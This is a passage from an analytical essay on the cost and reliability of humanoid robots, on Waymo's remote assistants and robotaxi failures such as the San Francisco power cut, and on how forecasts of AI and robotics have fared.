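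AgiBot has proposed a measure much like the denominator of this fraction. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* explains that the company multiplies the number of active robots by their autonomous hours and by their output relative to a benchmark. This is better than counting robots shipped, but a buyer also needs the numerator.

This example uses a mixture of published and assumed figures:

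| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $100,000 | Near the bottom of the range in a study by the consultancy NEXERY, without installation |
| Working life | 5 years | Assumed |
| Scheduled time | 6,000 hours a year | 20 hours a day for 300 days |
| Availability | 90% | Assumed: a breakdown every 216 hours, 24 hours to repair |
| Repairs | $20,000 a year | Assumed: 25 breakdowns at $800 each |
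| Supervision | $18,000 a year | Assumed: one person at $30 an hour for every ten robots |
| Speed | 40% of a person's | Kuavo's 35 to 40 seconds per cycle, against a worker's 15 |

The Czech news site Volný gives the NEXERY range as 2.2 to 4.9 million koruna per robot, very roughly $100,000 to $230,000. The speed may be generous for other tasks, since Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* (2026) reports that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. It adds that working 20 hours a day makes up for some of the difference.

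The robot costs $58,000 a year and does 2,160 hours' worth of a person's work, so each of those hours costs about $27. It works 20 hours a day and gets through slightly less than a person does in eight. At $30 an hour a person would cost $64,800 for the same work, so the robot wins, narrowly. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $27 |
| Robot works at 80% of a person's speed | $13 |
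| Robot works at 20% of a person's speed | $54 |
| Robot never breaks down | $16 |
| Breakdown every 100 hours, 48 hours to repair | $43 |
| Price halves | $22 |
| Installation brings the price to $500,000 | $64 |
| Owner replaces the robot after one year | $64 |
| One eight-hour shift a day | $41 |
| One supervisor for every 20 robots | $23 |
| One supervisor for every robot | $102 |

Speed matters most among the ordinary improvements because a faster robot spreads every other cost over more work. Doubling it saves more than eliminating breakdowns. According to Jacobs, UBTech aims for its humanoids to reach 80% of human efficiency by 2027, which would halve the cost on these assumptions. Supervision can raise the cost most, since a robot that needs its own minder costs more than three times as much as the person it replaces.

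Breakdowns still account for about $11 of the $27, counting repairs and lost time. The sceptics are right that this is a large cost, but it isn't large enough to decide the matter by itself. The $500,000 case uses an estimate by Ani Kelkar of McKinsey that the machine is only a fifth of what a company spends on deploying a robot.

The answer also depends on local wages. Suppose a worker costs $8 an hour, the robot costs $50,000 and repairs cost half as much as before. The robot then costs about $11 per hour of human-equivalent work, so hiring someone would be cheaper. Jacobs quotes an analyst who says most humanoid deployments in China are still state-funded pilots and concept tests, and the robots' higher cost may be part of the reason.

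Roland Berger projects an operating cost of about $2 an hour, at the robot prices of $20,000 to $30,000 it expects in 2035. For a robot that runs 6,000 hours a year, that is $12,000 a year. Buying a $25,000 robot that lasts five years takes $5,000 of this, which leaves $7,000 for repairs, electricity and supervision. Even if that were enough, a robot that was available 90% of the time and worked at 40% of a person's speed would cost about $5.60 for the work a person does in an hour. The projection therefore depends on robots becoming much faster and needing far less attention, as well as getting cheaper.

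A slow robot doesn't have to slow down the people around it. Brooks learned this when his company put a Baxter robot in a factory. According to Xconomy's *Baxter Meets World* (2014), the robot was 10 or 20% slower than a worker, but nobody had to wait for it because it stacked finished products on a pile instead of handing them to someone. With a stock of parts before and after it, a robot can work at its own pace and catch up when the workers go home. But each part still costs more if the robot takes longer over it.

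### Records from three factories

Leju Robotics' Kuavo humanoids work for ZhaoFeng Mechanical, which makes wheel-hub bearings. City News Service reports that they ran for about 1,000 hours in a year and finished more than 60,000 parts. When the robots arrived, they couldn't grip the parts steadily, and fixing that took some 15,000 practice grasps. They now handle more than ten kinds of part at 15 workstations.

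At a success rate of 98%, each robot would fail to load a part almost twice an hour, and with all 15 working there would be a failure every two minutes. Over the year's output, that rate allows for up to 1,200 failures. Most may not have needed a person's help, but the report doesn't give the number that did.

Sixty thousand parts in 1,000 hours is one a minute. That is a plausible pace for a single robot, so the 1,000 hours are probably the total for all the robots. If so, each robot worked only about 70 hours in the year, less than two working weeks.

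City News Service adds that the robots' mean time between failures (MTBF) has "met required standards" but gives no figure. The robots had run for too few hours for anyone to have measured a high one. Even 1,000 hours without a breakdown would show with 95% confidence only that their MTBF was above about 330 hours, because the chance of no breakdown in 1,000 hours at an MTBF of 333 is e^(−3), or 5%. Showing an MTBF of 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours without a failure, which fifteen robots could log in 100 days at 20 hours a day.

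Figure's robots at BMW did one job, which was to take sheet-metal parts from racks and place them on a fixture for welding. They ran ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Each part had to go within five millimetres of its place in two seconds. The company set three targets:

- finish a cycle in 84 seconds, including 37 for loading
- place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles
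- need no human intervention during a shift

Figure publishes no results against these targets, as Assembly Magazine also observed. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts is 30,000 cycles, which matches the 30,000 cars Figure reports. Over 1,250 hours, that is roughly one cycle every 150 seconds. The robots may well have met the 84-second target and spent the remaining time waiting for the next car, so the average doesn't show that they were too slow.

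The accuracy target was stricter than Kuavo's record. If each part independently has a 98% chance of going in correctly, all three go in correctly only about 94% of the time. To reach 99% per cycle, the robot has to place about 99.7% of parts correctly.

Figure calls its hardware failures "minimal" without giving a count. Two breakdowns in 1,250 hours would mean an MTBF of 625 hours. Ten would mean 125 hours, which would require a technician about every two and a half weeks on that schedule. BMW seems to have been satisfied, because it plans to deploy Figure 03, according to a caption in *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop* (Edwards, 2026). Figure has begun retiring all its Figure 02 robots. At this early stage, a robot may become obsolete while it still works, so its owner may not get the five years of use that the cost example assumes.

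Brooks's Sawyer robot in Oregon has by far the longest record of the three, at 35,236 hours. I-Connect007's *Rethink Robotics' Sawyer Robot Set for Global Deployment* gives Sawyer's rated life as 35,000 hours, so this one lasted as long as its designers intended. Brooks does not say how many repairs it needed, and he chose it from the thousands of robots his company sold. It was also a single arm that did not walk.

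At one machine shop, Fitzpatrick Manufacturing, the Sawyer robot needed little supervision. According to The Robot Report, four employees who had each stood at a machine for ten hours a day now spent about one hour looking after Sawyer for every 1,000 pieces it produced. At $30 an hour, that supervision costs three cents a piece. The shop also made 300 more pieces a day. This is a customer success story, and less successful customers rarely get written up, but it shows how a narrow task can lower the cost of supervision.

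### Conventional industrial robots

High maintenance costs are not a problem with robots in general. Renault runs 11,000 conventional industrial robots, by Volný's account, and it probably wouldn't if repairs used up the savings. Makers of such arms commonly quote a mean time between failures in the tens of thousands of hours. If a robot fails every 50,000 hours on average and waits 48 hours for parts each time, it is still available 99.9% of the time. Factories replace grease, cables and backup batteries on a schedule, so most maintenance happens during planned stops.

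These arms are dependable largely because their work is limited. They stand in one place, repeat movements whose loads engineers have calculated, and cannot fall over. They are also faster. City News Service says a fixed arm can finish a loading cycle in 10 seconds. Shaun Edwards, whose company sells parcel-handling robots and so competes with humanoids, writes that the best humanoid demonstrations sort around 1,000 parcels an hour, against 1,300 to nearly 3,000 for specialised machines.

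A fixed arm needs a factory arranged around it, however. Volný notes that rebuilding a hall designed for people often costs more than the robot. Small manufacturers that often change their products would have to rearrange the factory repeatedly. For them the alternative to a humanoid is usually a person, so they might accept far more breakdowns than Renault would. Even so, Roland Berger says that for the simplest jobs, such as moving boxes and loading machines, companies often deploy humanoids to learn about the robots and gather data, and only partly to save money.

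The claim is more plausible for humanoids, though the evidence is thin. None of the three factory records includes a count of breakdowns, and Volný reports that nobody has publicly documented a payback on a factory line. A humanoid has more joints than an arm, less room for cooling and bigger shocks to absorb, so today's models probably don't come close to an arm's mean time between failures.

Brooks estimates that a technique needs at least ten years to get from a laboratory demonstration to 99.9% reliability, and ten more for each further nine. Xiaomi improved much faster at feeding nuts, cutting its robot's failures by four fifths in four months. But that was one task in one factory, and the success rate measures only how well the robot handles nuts. Better software can raise that rate in a few months. Finding out whether a bearing will last five years takes longer, although engineers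 can shorten the test by running parts under heavier loads in a laboratory.

### Falling prices

Humanoids are getting cheaper. One of Ludovic Righetti's first humanoids, now a skeleton in his New York University laboratory, cost about $1 million new in the mid-2000s. An equivalent Chinese machine now costs around $50,000, according to the Hindustan Times. The average price of a humanoid from Unitree, a Chinese maker, fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, from 593,400 yuan to 166,400 (about $23,000). Unitree also began selling smaller models in that period, so the price of a full-sized robot probably fell less.

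Industrial models cost more. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025) reports that a car-parts supplier in Sichuan bought nearly 100 of AgiBot's wheeled A2-W robots in 2025 for "tens of millions of yuan". That is at least 200,000 yuan each, and possibly several times as much. AgiBot's co-founder Peng Zhihui told China Daily (2025) that at scale its robots would cost less than 200,000 yuan, or $27,500. Edwards quotes a leading developer's figure of several hundred thousand dollars per robot. Edwards also notes that American buyers may not get the Chinese prices, because the US Federal Communications Commission has moved to ban imports of Chinese humanoids on security grounds.

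Much of the saving on robot parts comes from other industries. Brooks credits smartphones with cheap cameras and motion sensors, electric scooters with strong motors and batteries, and smart appliances with $3 processors. Volný cites McKinsey's estimate that motors, sensors, computers and batteries make up 85 to 90% of a humanoid's cost, so cheaper parts lower the price almost in proportion.

They also make repairs cheaper. In the cost example, halving both the purchase price and the repair bills lowers the cost per hour from $27 to about $18. If hands were cheap enough, an owner could treat them as consumables, like drill bits, and replace them every few months. But a part that costs half as much and fails twice as often saves no money on parts, and it doubles the number of times the robot stops.

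Estimates of humanoid sales vary widely. City News Service gives about 18,000 shipments in China in 2025 and expects 62,500 in 2026. In April, Amazing Shenzhen (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley had forecast 28,000 Chinese sales for 2026. Counterpoint counted a little over 22,000 worldwide in the first half of the year, which suggests that Morgan Stanley's forecast was too low. Reaching 62,500 would require almost twice as many in the second half as in the first.

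*Automated humanoids production line in place* (Qiu, 2026) reports that Leju and a partner have opened a production line in Foshan that can make over 10,000 humanoid robots a year. UBTech planned to make 10,000 in 2026 after delivering 500 in 2025. Leju's figure is capacity and UBTech's 2026 figure is a plan, so neither measures sales, and most of the robots sold so far do not work in factories.

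About 2,900 humanoid robots went into manufacturing in the first half of 2026. If each worked a single shift for a year, they would run for more than five million hours in total, several thousand times the total at BMW. That would be enough to measure the mean time between failures (MTBF) properly, if the makers or their customers publish the breakdowns.

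## The people who step in when driverless cars and robots fail

In the humanoid cost example, the robot's work cost more than four times as much when every robot had its own supervisor as when 20 robots shared one. How many machines one person can supervise depends on how long each intervention takes and on the intervention rate, which is how often a person must step in per task, mile or hour. The best evidence comes from driverless taxis, because they work in public and regulators question their owners.

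When a driverless car or robot needs help, a person can drive it remotely, advise it remotely or go to it. A remote driver steers the machine and so can handle only one at a time. A remote adviser answers a question or suggests a path, which may take seconds, while the machine keeps control of its own movements. Sending someone to close a door or tow the machine away is expensive, even when machines rarely need it.

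### Who helps a Waymo

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a system in which nobody watches each car continuously. When a car's software is unsure what to do, it sends a request to a remote assistant, whose advice it can use or reject. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which each week drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

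Waymo told Congress that it does not drive its cars remotely. Some of its American staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 miles an hour to clear a lane, but had done so only in training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Tesla lets its remote staff drive its taxis at up to 10 miles an hour.

Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, lists three crews who help Waymo's cars during rides: customer support, remote assistants, and gig workers who use an app called Honk. Waymo pays the gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open, and tow-truck operators find stuck cars through the same app. Other staff clean the cars and plug them in. A human taxi driver does most of these tasks as part of the job.

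Bystanders sometimes help too. In November 2025 an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past a lorry that was unloading outside Brooks's house, and he walked towards the car three times to keep it back. It eventually turned round and left. Brooks infers that a remote assistant had redirected it.

Nobody outside the companies knows the intervention rate. US Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven driverless-vehicle companies for it, and all seven refused (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). Brooks reports a common belief that a person helps every few miles. Waymo's staffing figures allow a rough check. Its cars drive four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour an assistant is on duty. If assistants are busy half the time, the cars send a request about every six miles if each request takes 30 seconds, or every 23 miles if each takes two minutes. So the common belief could be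 true, but these figures can't confirm it.

The rate also depends on what counts as an intervention. A former remote operator reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day, but Waymo had reported only 21 "disengagements" of its software in more than 600,000 miles during 2020, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo argues that only an expert review of each stop can establish whether a car needed the help it received.

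Brooks may be right that the intervention rate will decide whether driverless taxis make money, but remote advice is probably not the main cost. At $30 an hour each, 70 assistants cost $2,100 an hour, or about 88 cents a ride, and staff in the Philippines presumably cost less. One $20 visit to close a door costs as much as remote advice for about 23 rides.

### The power cut of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on the Saturday before Christmas. Waymo's filing to California's utilities commission (2026) gives the fullest account of what the driverless cars did.

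The first traffic lights went dark around noon. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers must, and for some hours the cars had no notable trouble. But the software sometimes requested confirmation from a person that it was safe to cross, and the car stood still until the answer came.

At about 5 pm, around sunset, these requests rose far above their usual number. Answers took longer, so more cars waited at junctions. The legal scholar Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. In that case a company may have to free particular cars first, which is hard if its system treats every car separately. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

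Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. Several reports counted these stops as "more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis", nearly twice as many cars as were there. Some of the stops were ordinary traffic delays. In more than 96% of the stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it.

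The stops still did harm. A city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026) reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself.

### Staffing for an ordinary day and a bad one

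Waymo has one assistant on duty for every 43 cars, so about 20 assistants would cover 800 cars in one city. If each car sends one request per hour of driving on an ordinary day, and each answer takes a minute, about 13 assistants would be busy on average. More than 20 cars would need help at once only about 3% of the time.

Now suppose a power cut makes each car send a request after every ten minutes of driving. With 20 assistants, each car would wait 29 minutes and then spend one minute getting its answer.

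| 800 cars, one minute per answer | Ordinary day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants busy if no car has to wait | 13 | 73 |
| Cars waiting, with 20 assistants | Almost none | 580 |
| Cars waiting, with 34 assistants | Almost none | 426 |

The last row assumes that all 70 assistants can help cars in any city. The other 2,200 cars in the fleet would keep 36 assistants busy, leaving 34 for the city without power, where more than half of the cars would still be waiting.

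The request rates in this example are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. One day like this a year would raise the yearly average number of requests per hour of driving by only about 1.4%. A company could therefore publish a low average intervention rate and still have its cars jam a city, because an average doesn't show whether failures happen together. Robots that share software, a phone network or a power supply are also likely to fail together.

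A company can keep more staff on call or make its machines send fewer requests. Waymo says its staff now get an alert when requests about dark traffic signals surge, and it can mark a blackout area so that cars there need fewer confirmations. Brooks regards the confirmation check as a leftover "debugging feature" that Waymo should have made unnecessary before it deployed cars at this scale. Cutting the requests should prevent the same jam in the next power cut, but it won't help much in an emergency that nobody has planned for. Brooks worries in particular about an earthquake that also brings down the phone network.

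### Freeways and fireworks in 2026

The phone network failed on 4 July 2026, when crowds gathered for fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of Waymos got stuck in the traffic, and some ran out of power and needed towing. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC7 San Francisco (*July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026) that a car without communications can't get help, and that a few dozen assistants can't free 100 cars at once. At one junction, several robotaxis sat behind a disabled one instead of driving round it, and human drivers were slow to realise that they had to pass the whole line, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026).

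On freeways, the cars failed by driving on when they should have stopped. Five Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles to change their software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, attributes the failures to software that did not recognise the zones or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The remedy also included more remote assistance for cars that enter such a zone.

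In May Waymo said its cars passed construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Seven failures in 10,000 would be a success rate of 99.93%, or just over three nines. But the 10,000 apparently includes city streets, so the success rate on freeways was probably lower. The failures came in clusters. Every car of the same generation runs much the same software, so if one car misreads a row of cones, the next is likely to misread it too.

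The problem continued after the software update. On 5 November three Waymos entered a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and a day later one tried to get round police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company then stopped freeway rides in every market. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

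### The case that the arrangement works

Waymo's safety record is strong. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, regardless of fault. It puts the differences at 841 and 55 crashes, which implies about 185 injury crashes instead of 1,026, and about three serious ones instead of 58. Even if Waymo was lucky and nine serious crashes would be a fairer figure, that would still be 84% fewer.

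These are a company's own calculations, but independent research reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than with human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, one of the four cities, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers.

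Waymo compares its cars with human crash rates for surface streets, so its results don't show how safe the cars are on freeways. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out that the software keeps changing, so many of the miles come from versions no longer on the road. Crash figures also leave out the harm a stationary car can do, such as blocking an ambulance for 40 minutes.

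Remote help can cause errors. Federal investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after receiving wrong information from a remote assistant. Waymo says its software can reject bad advice, but in this case the software did not do so.

Even so, the staffing ratio is impressive. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, four million miles a week means about 1,600 cars are moving at a typical moment. A conventional taxi company would need 1,600 drivers at work, while Waymo needs 70 assistants. Even if Waymo's other crews were five times as large as that group, 420 people would be doing the work of 1,600 drivers. On this view, it matters little that Waymo still needs some human helpers. The Autopian calls much of the reaction to Waymo's remote staff alarmist, but agrees that officials should investigate every incident.

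Customers seem content with Waymo. Its weekly rides rose from more than 400,000 in February to 500,000 in May, when the company was aiming for a million a week during 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). In mid-November Waymo still put the figure at more than half a million, so growth seems to have slowed.

### Remote operators for other robots

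Home robots are much further from Waymo's ratio. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that every humanoid company's current plans for customers' homes involved a person operating the robot remotely. This is remote driving, with one operator per robot, so the work takes at least as much labour as before. A company can still profit if its operators earn much less than local cleaners, or if it mainly wants the recordings as training data.

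Brooks applies similar reasoning to the small robots that deliver food on pavements, counting at least three people in every delivery: one who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who stands ready to take over. The first two also handle food that a human courier brings, so this count is a little unfair. The operator is the only extra person, and the added cost depends on how many robots each operator covers.

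Brooks's own company, Robust AI, makes warehouse robots that have no remote operators. Anyone nearby can redirect a robot by its handlebar. The robots still need people, but those people already work in the warehouse, and each intervention takes only a moment. A driverless taxi stopped at a dark junction at night has no such workers nearby.

### Whether a service with remote help is autonomous

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, the car drives itself, but a person must take over when the car signals them to. At level 4, the car never needs a person to take over within a set area and set conditions. Companies and reporters usually treat Waymo's service as level 4. Brooks says it only looks like level 4 from outside, because remote help is "not what level 4 promises".

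For Smith, the answer depends on what a car does while it waits for advice. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stopping place, the system is level 4. If it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, Smith thinks it is arguably level 3. By this test, the same cars could be level 4 on most days but not on 20 December. Reimer is blunter in an interview with Sataua for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), saying, "It is not autonomous driving." He calls it highly automated, with many people behind the scenes.

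Whether a forecast about driverless cars was correct depends on the definition of "driverless". In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He admits that Waymo now has a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. But he labels it "hemming and hawing", his term for things that seem to have arrived while people quietly do part of the work. An optimist can say that Brooks was wrong, since anyone in San Francisco can order a car with nobody in the driver's seat, while Brooks can answer that companies promised cars that needed no human help and that nobody has delivered them.

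Both are right about the facts. Brooks's complaint has some merit, because in 2018 people expected driverless cars to save money by removing the human driver, and a service that needed one helper per car would have saved nothing. His complaint is weaker against a service with one remote assistant for every 43 cars. He has since relaxed his terms and now counts services like Waymo's when he scores his prediction about how many cities will have driverless taxis.

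The meaning of a term can also change. "Flying car" used to mean a vehicle that could both drive and fly, and now usually means an electric helicopter with several rotors that can't drive. Forecasters could avoid some arguments over definitions by predicting numbers instead, such as how many machines one person looks after and how many stop at once on the worst day of the year. Waymo has published the first number for its remote assistants, and the power cut in San Francisco provided some evidence about the second.

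## How long new technology takes to spread, and how forecasts have fared

Brooks's 2018 prediction about driverless taxis came from his general view that new technology spreads more slowly than people expect. He sets out that view in an August 2026 essay, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, which separates four processes that run at different speeds.

| Process | How long it takes | Brooks's example |
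|---|---|---|
| Research, from an idea to solid laboratory demonstrations | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks took about 60 years to lead to language models |
| Hype | He gives no figure | Advertisements for "AI agents" took over San Francisco's buses in about a year |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Bell Labs began Unix in 1969, and Microsoft adopted its descendant Linux in 2012 |
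| Change in the whole economy | More than 50 years of deployment at scale | Electricity in homes, air travel, shipping containers |

Brooks writes that once a technique works well in the laboratory, a gold rush begins, with a major improvement every six months or so. Deployment is slower because the maker still has to find suppliers, build factories and support customers, and warehouse operators have to want to change how they work. Someone who mistakes the pace of laboratory improvement for the pace of deployment may expect a new robot in every warehouse within two years.

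In 1985 Brooks and, independently, two researchers in Toulouse published the same way for a robot to correct its map when it recognises a place it has already visited. Brooks recalls in *Deployment at scale takes decades* that hundreds of people then worked on the idea for 20 years, and that it took about 30 years to become practical. The warehouse robots his company now sells depend on it.

When a reader of the August essay asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had believed this in all his examples and had been wrong. That is a fair warning, but it isn't evidence about AI. AI products have now been on sale long enough to provide some evidence.

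### Software since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In August 2026 the company announced more than a billion active users and more than two million business customers, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. Sacra put ChatGPT alone at 1.2 billion weekly users by November. This software plainly took less than twenty years to reach people.

Coding agents, which became a distinct kind of product only in the first half of 2025, spread quickly too. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of them, such as a change that names an agent as co-author, and estimated that 22 to 29% of the projects had used one. A follow-up from June, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), found traces in more than two thirds of new projects, compared with just over a quarter of older ones.

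These studies count a single trace of agent use as adoption, so they don't show how much of the work agents do. The difference in adoption between new and old projects gives Brooks some support. He says software spreads slowly because people don't want to change practices that already work, and a new project has no such practices. Even so, agents reached a quarter of established projects in about a year, which is fast.

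Brooks's own examples involve replacing something that works. Linux had to displace other operating systems. His January 2025 scorecard cites IPv6, an internet address system that was supposed to replace the old one by about 2003. The old system still carried more than half of the traffic in 2024, because many organisations have to switch together. By contrast, a person can try a chatbot with only a browser.

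The answer also depends on the start and end dates chosen. Brooks counts Unix from its first development. If language models are likewise counted from the transformer paper of 2017, they took nine years to reach a billion users, which is still less than half of 20 years. His end date for Linux favors his case, since Google was running on Linux in the late 1990s, long before Microsoft adopted it.

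The 20-year rule therefore doesn't hold for how fast people start using software. It may still hold for how long companies take to reorganise their work around software, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. Four years is too short to test that.

### Cars and household robots

Brooks's case is stronger for hardware. In 1987 he attended a talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich, and in 2012 he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars. Krietzberg, in *Progress & Predictions 2025*, puts Waymo's rides at more than 700,000 in 2023 and more than four million in 2024. In November 2026 Waymo reported half a million rides a week, a rate of 26 million a year. The technology therefore took more than 35 years to go from a working car to a substantial service, which still covers only a few American cities.

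The most successful household robots do one simple job. A company that Brooks co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. In 2018 he predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home, including its steps and clutter, would not be on sale before 2030, or affordable before 2035. In mid-2026 he wrote that even those dates might be too early, because nobody had shown such a robot in a laboratory.

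The head of one humanoid company, by contrast, has said that its robots will be in 10% of American households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. If makers worldwide ship 45,000 humanoids in 2026, about twice the number shipped in the first half, annual shipments would have to almost quadruple every year to reach that total by the end of 2030, even if every robot went to an American home.

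Hardware can still spread faster than sceptics expect. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. Brooks calls this growth phenomenal and admits he did not expect it. But Falcon 9 was already a proven product with paying customers in 2018, a stage humanoid robots have not reached.

### Predictions and outcomes

The table treats sceptics and optimists alike, listing what each predicted, for when, and what happened.

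| Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks, 2018 | No driverless taxis with free choice of stops in a major US city before 2032 | Waymo offers this in San Francisco, with remote help |
| Brooks, 2018 | No driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | Waymo aimed for about ten cities by the end of 2026 |
| Brooks, 2018 | Electric cars below 30% of US car sales until at least 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
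| Tesla's chief executive, October 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of 2025 | He cut the target to about 60 the next month |
| Waymo | Service in Austin and Atlanta in 2025 | Both opened |
| Waymo | A million rides a week during 2026 | A little over half a million in mid-November |
| OpenAI | A billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 | About seven months late |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
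| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | OpenAI revenue running at $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |

Brooks did well on his predictions about cars, except for the one in the first row, which he grades "hemming and hawing". Under the looser terms he now uses for the 50-city prediction, his 2032 date would be wrong by about eight years.

He also judged one of his AI predictions generously. In 2018 he predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models as that thing, although they are deep neural networks, and he had earlier guessed it might be neurosymbolic AI. By his own account, other predictions were too optimistic. He had expected a laboratory demonstration by about 2025 of a robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house, and has yet to see one.

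Marcus's 2022 claim that deep learning was hitting a wall is harder to score because it gave no deadline. If he meant that models would stop improving, GPT-4 disproved the claim a year later, and the proofs of 2026 confirmed that it was wrong. The claim has held up better if he meant that models would keep inventing facts and failing unpredictably, since the best model of late 2026 still gets some elementary questions wrong.

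Company heads have the worst record on driverless cars. Brooks tracks 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he judges that none has come true. General Motors spent about $10 billion on its Cruise robotaxis before closing the programme in December 2024. Tesla's chief executive wanted to expand the company's robotaxi service to six more cities by the end of 2025, but it reached none.

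Promises about software have come closer to being met on time than promises about cars. OpenAI reached its goal of a billion users seven months late (The Next Web, *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*, 2026). There is still little evidence on how promises about humanoid robots have fared, and only year-end figures will show whether UBTech made the 10,000 it planned for 2026.

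### Forecasters who expected too little

Many people who don't sell robots or AI models have underestimated AI progress. From 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran contests to forecast AI scores on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the actual scores fell at the upper edge of what AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, had thought likely. AI researchers did better in the second year, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

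A larger tournament in 2022 asked 169 experts and superforecasters about AI, climate, weapons and other subjects. By the summer of 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening so early, and experts had given 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide capture plants would take from the air. Superforecasters predicted 0.32 million tonnes a year by 2024 and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

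These results fit Brooks's distinction between software and hardware, but suggest he is too pessimistic about software. They also reflect poorly on expertise, since individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that extended the existing trend.

Believers in rapid progress have made better guesses about benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030:

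| Measure | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The revenue error is the most interesting because it concerns use rather than test scores. Customers were paying almost twice what even these enthusiasts had expected. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave forecasters an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that their forecasts would still have been far too low with the correct one.

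Forecasts made in 2026 have aged quickly too. In April and May, panels of experts, superforecasters and members of the public predicted the longest 80% time horizon that AI would reach on METR's tasks by the end of the year. The median answers ranged from 3 to 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). (Naam's figure of four hours for the same model is higher.)

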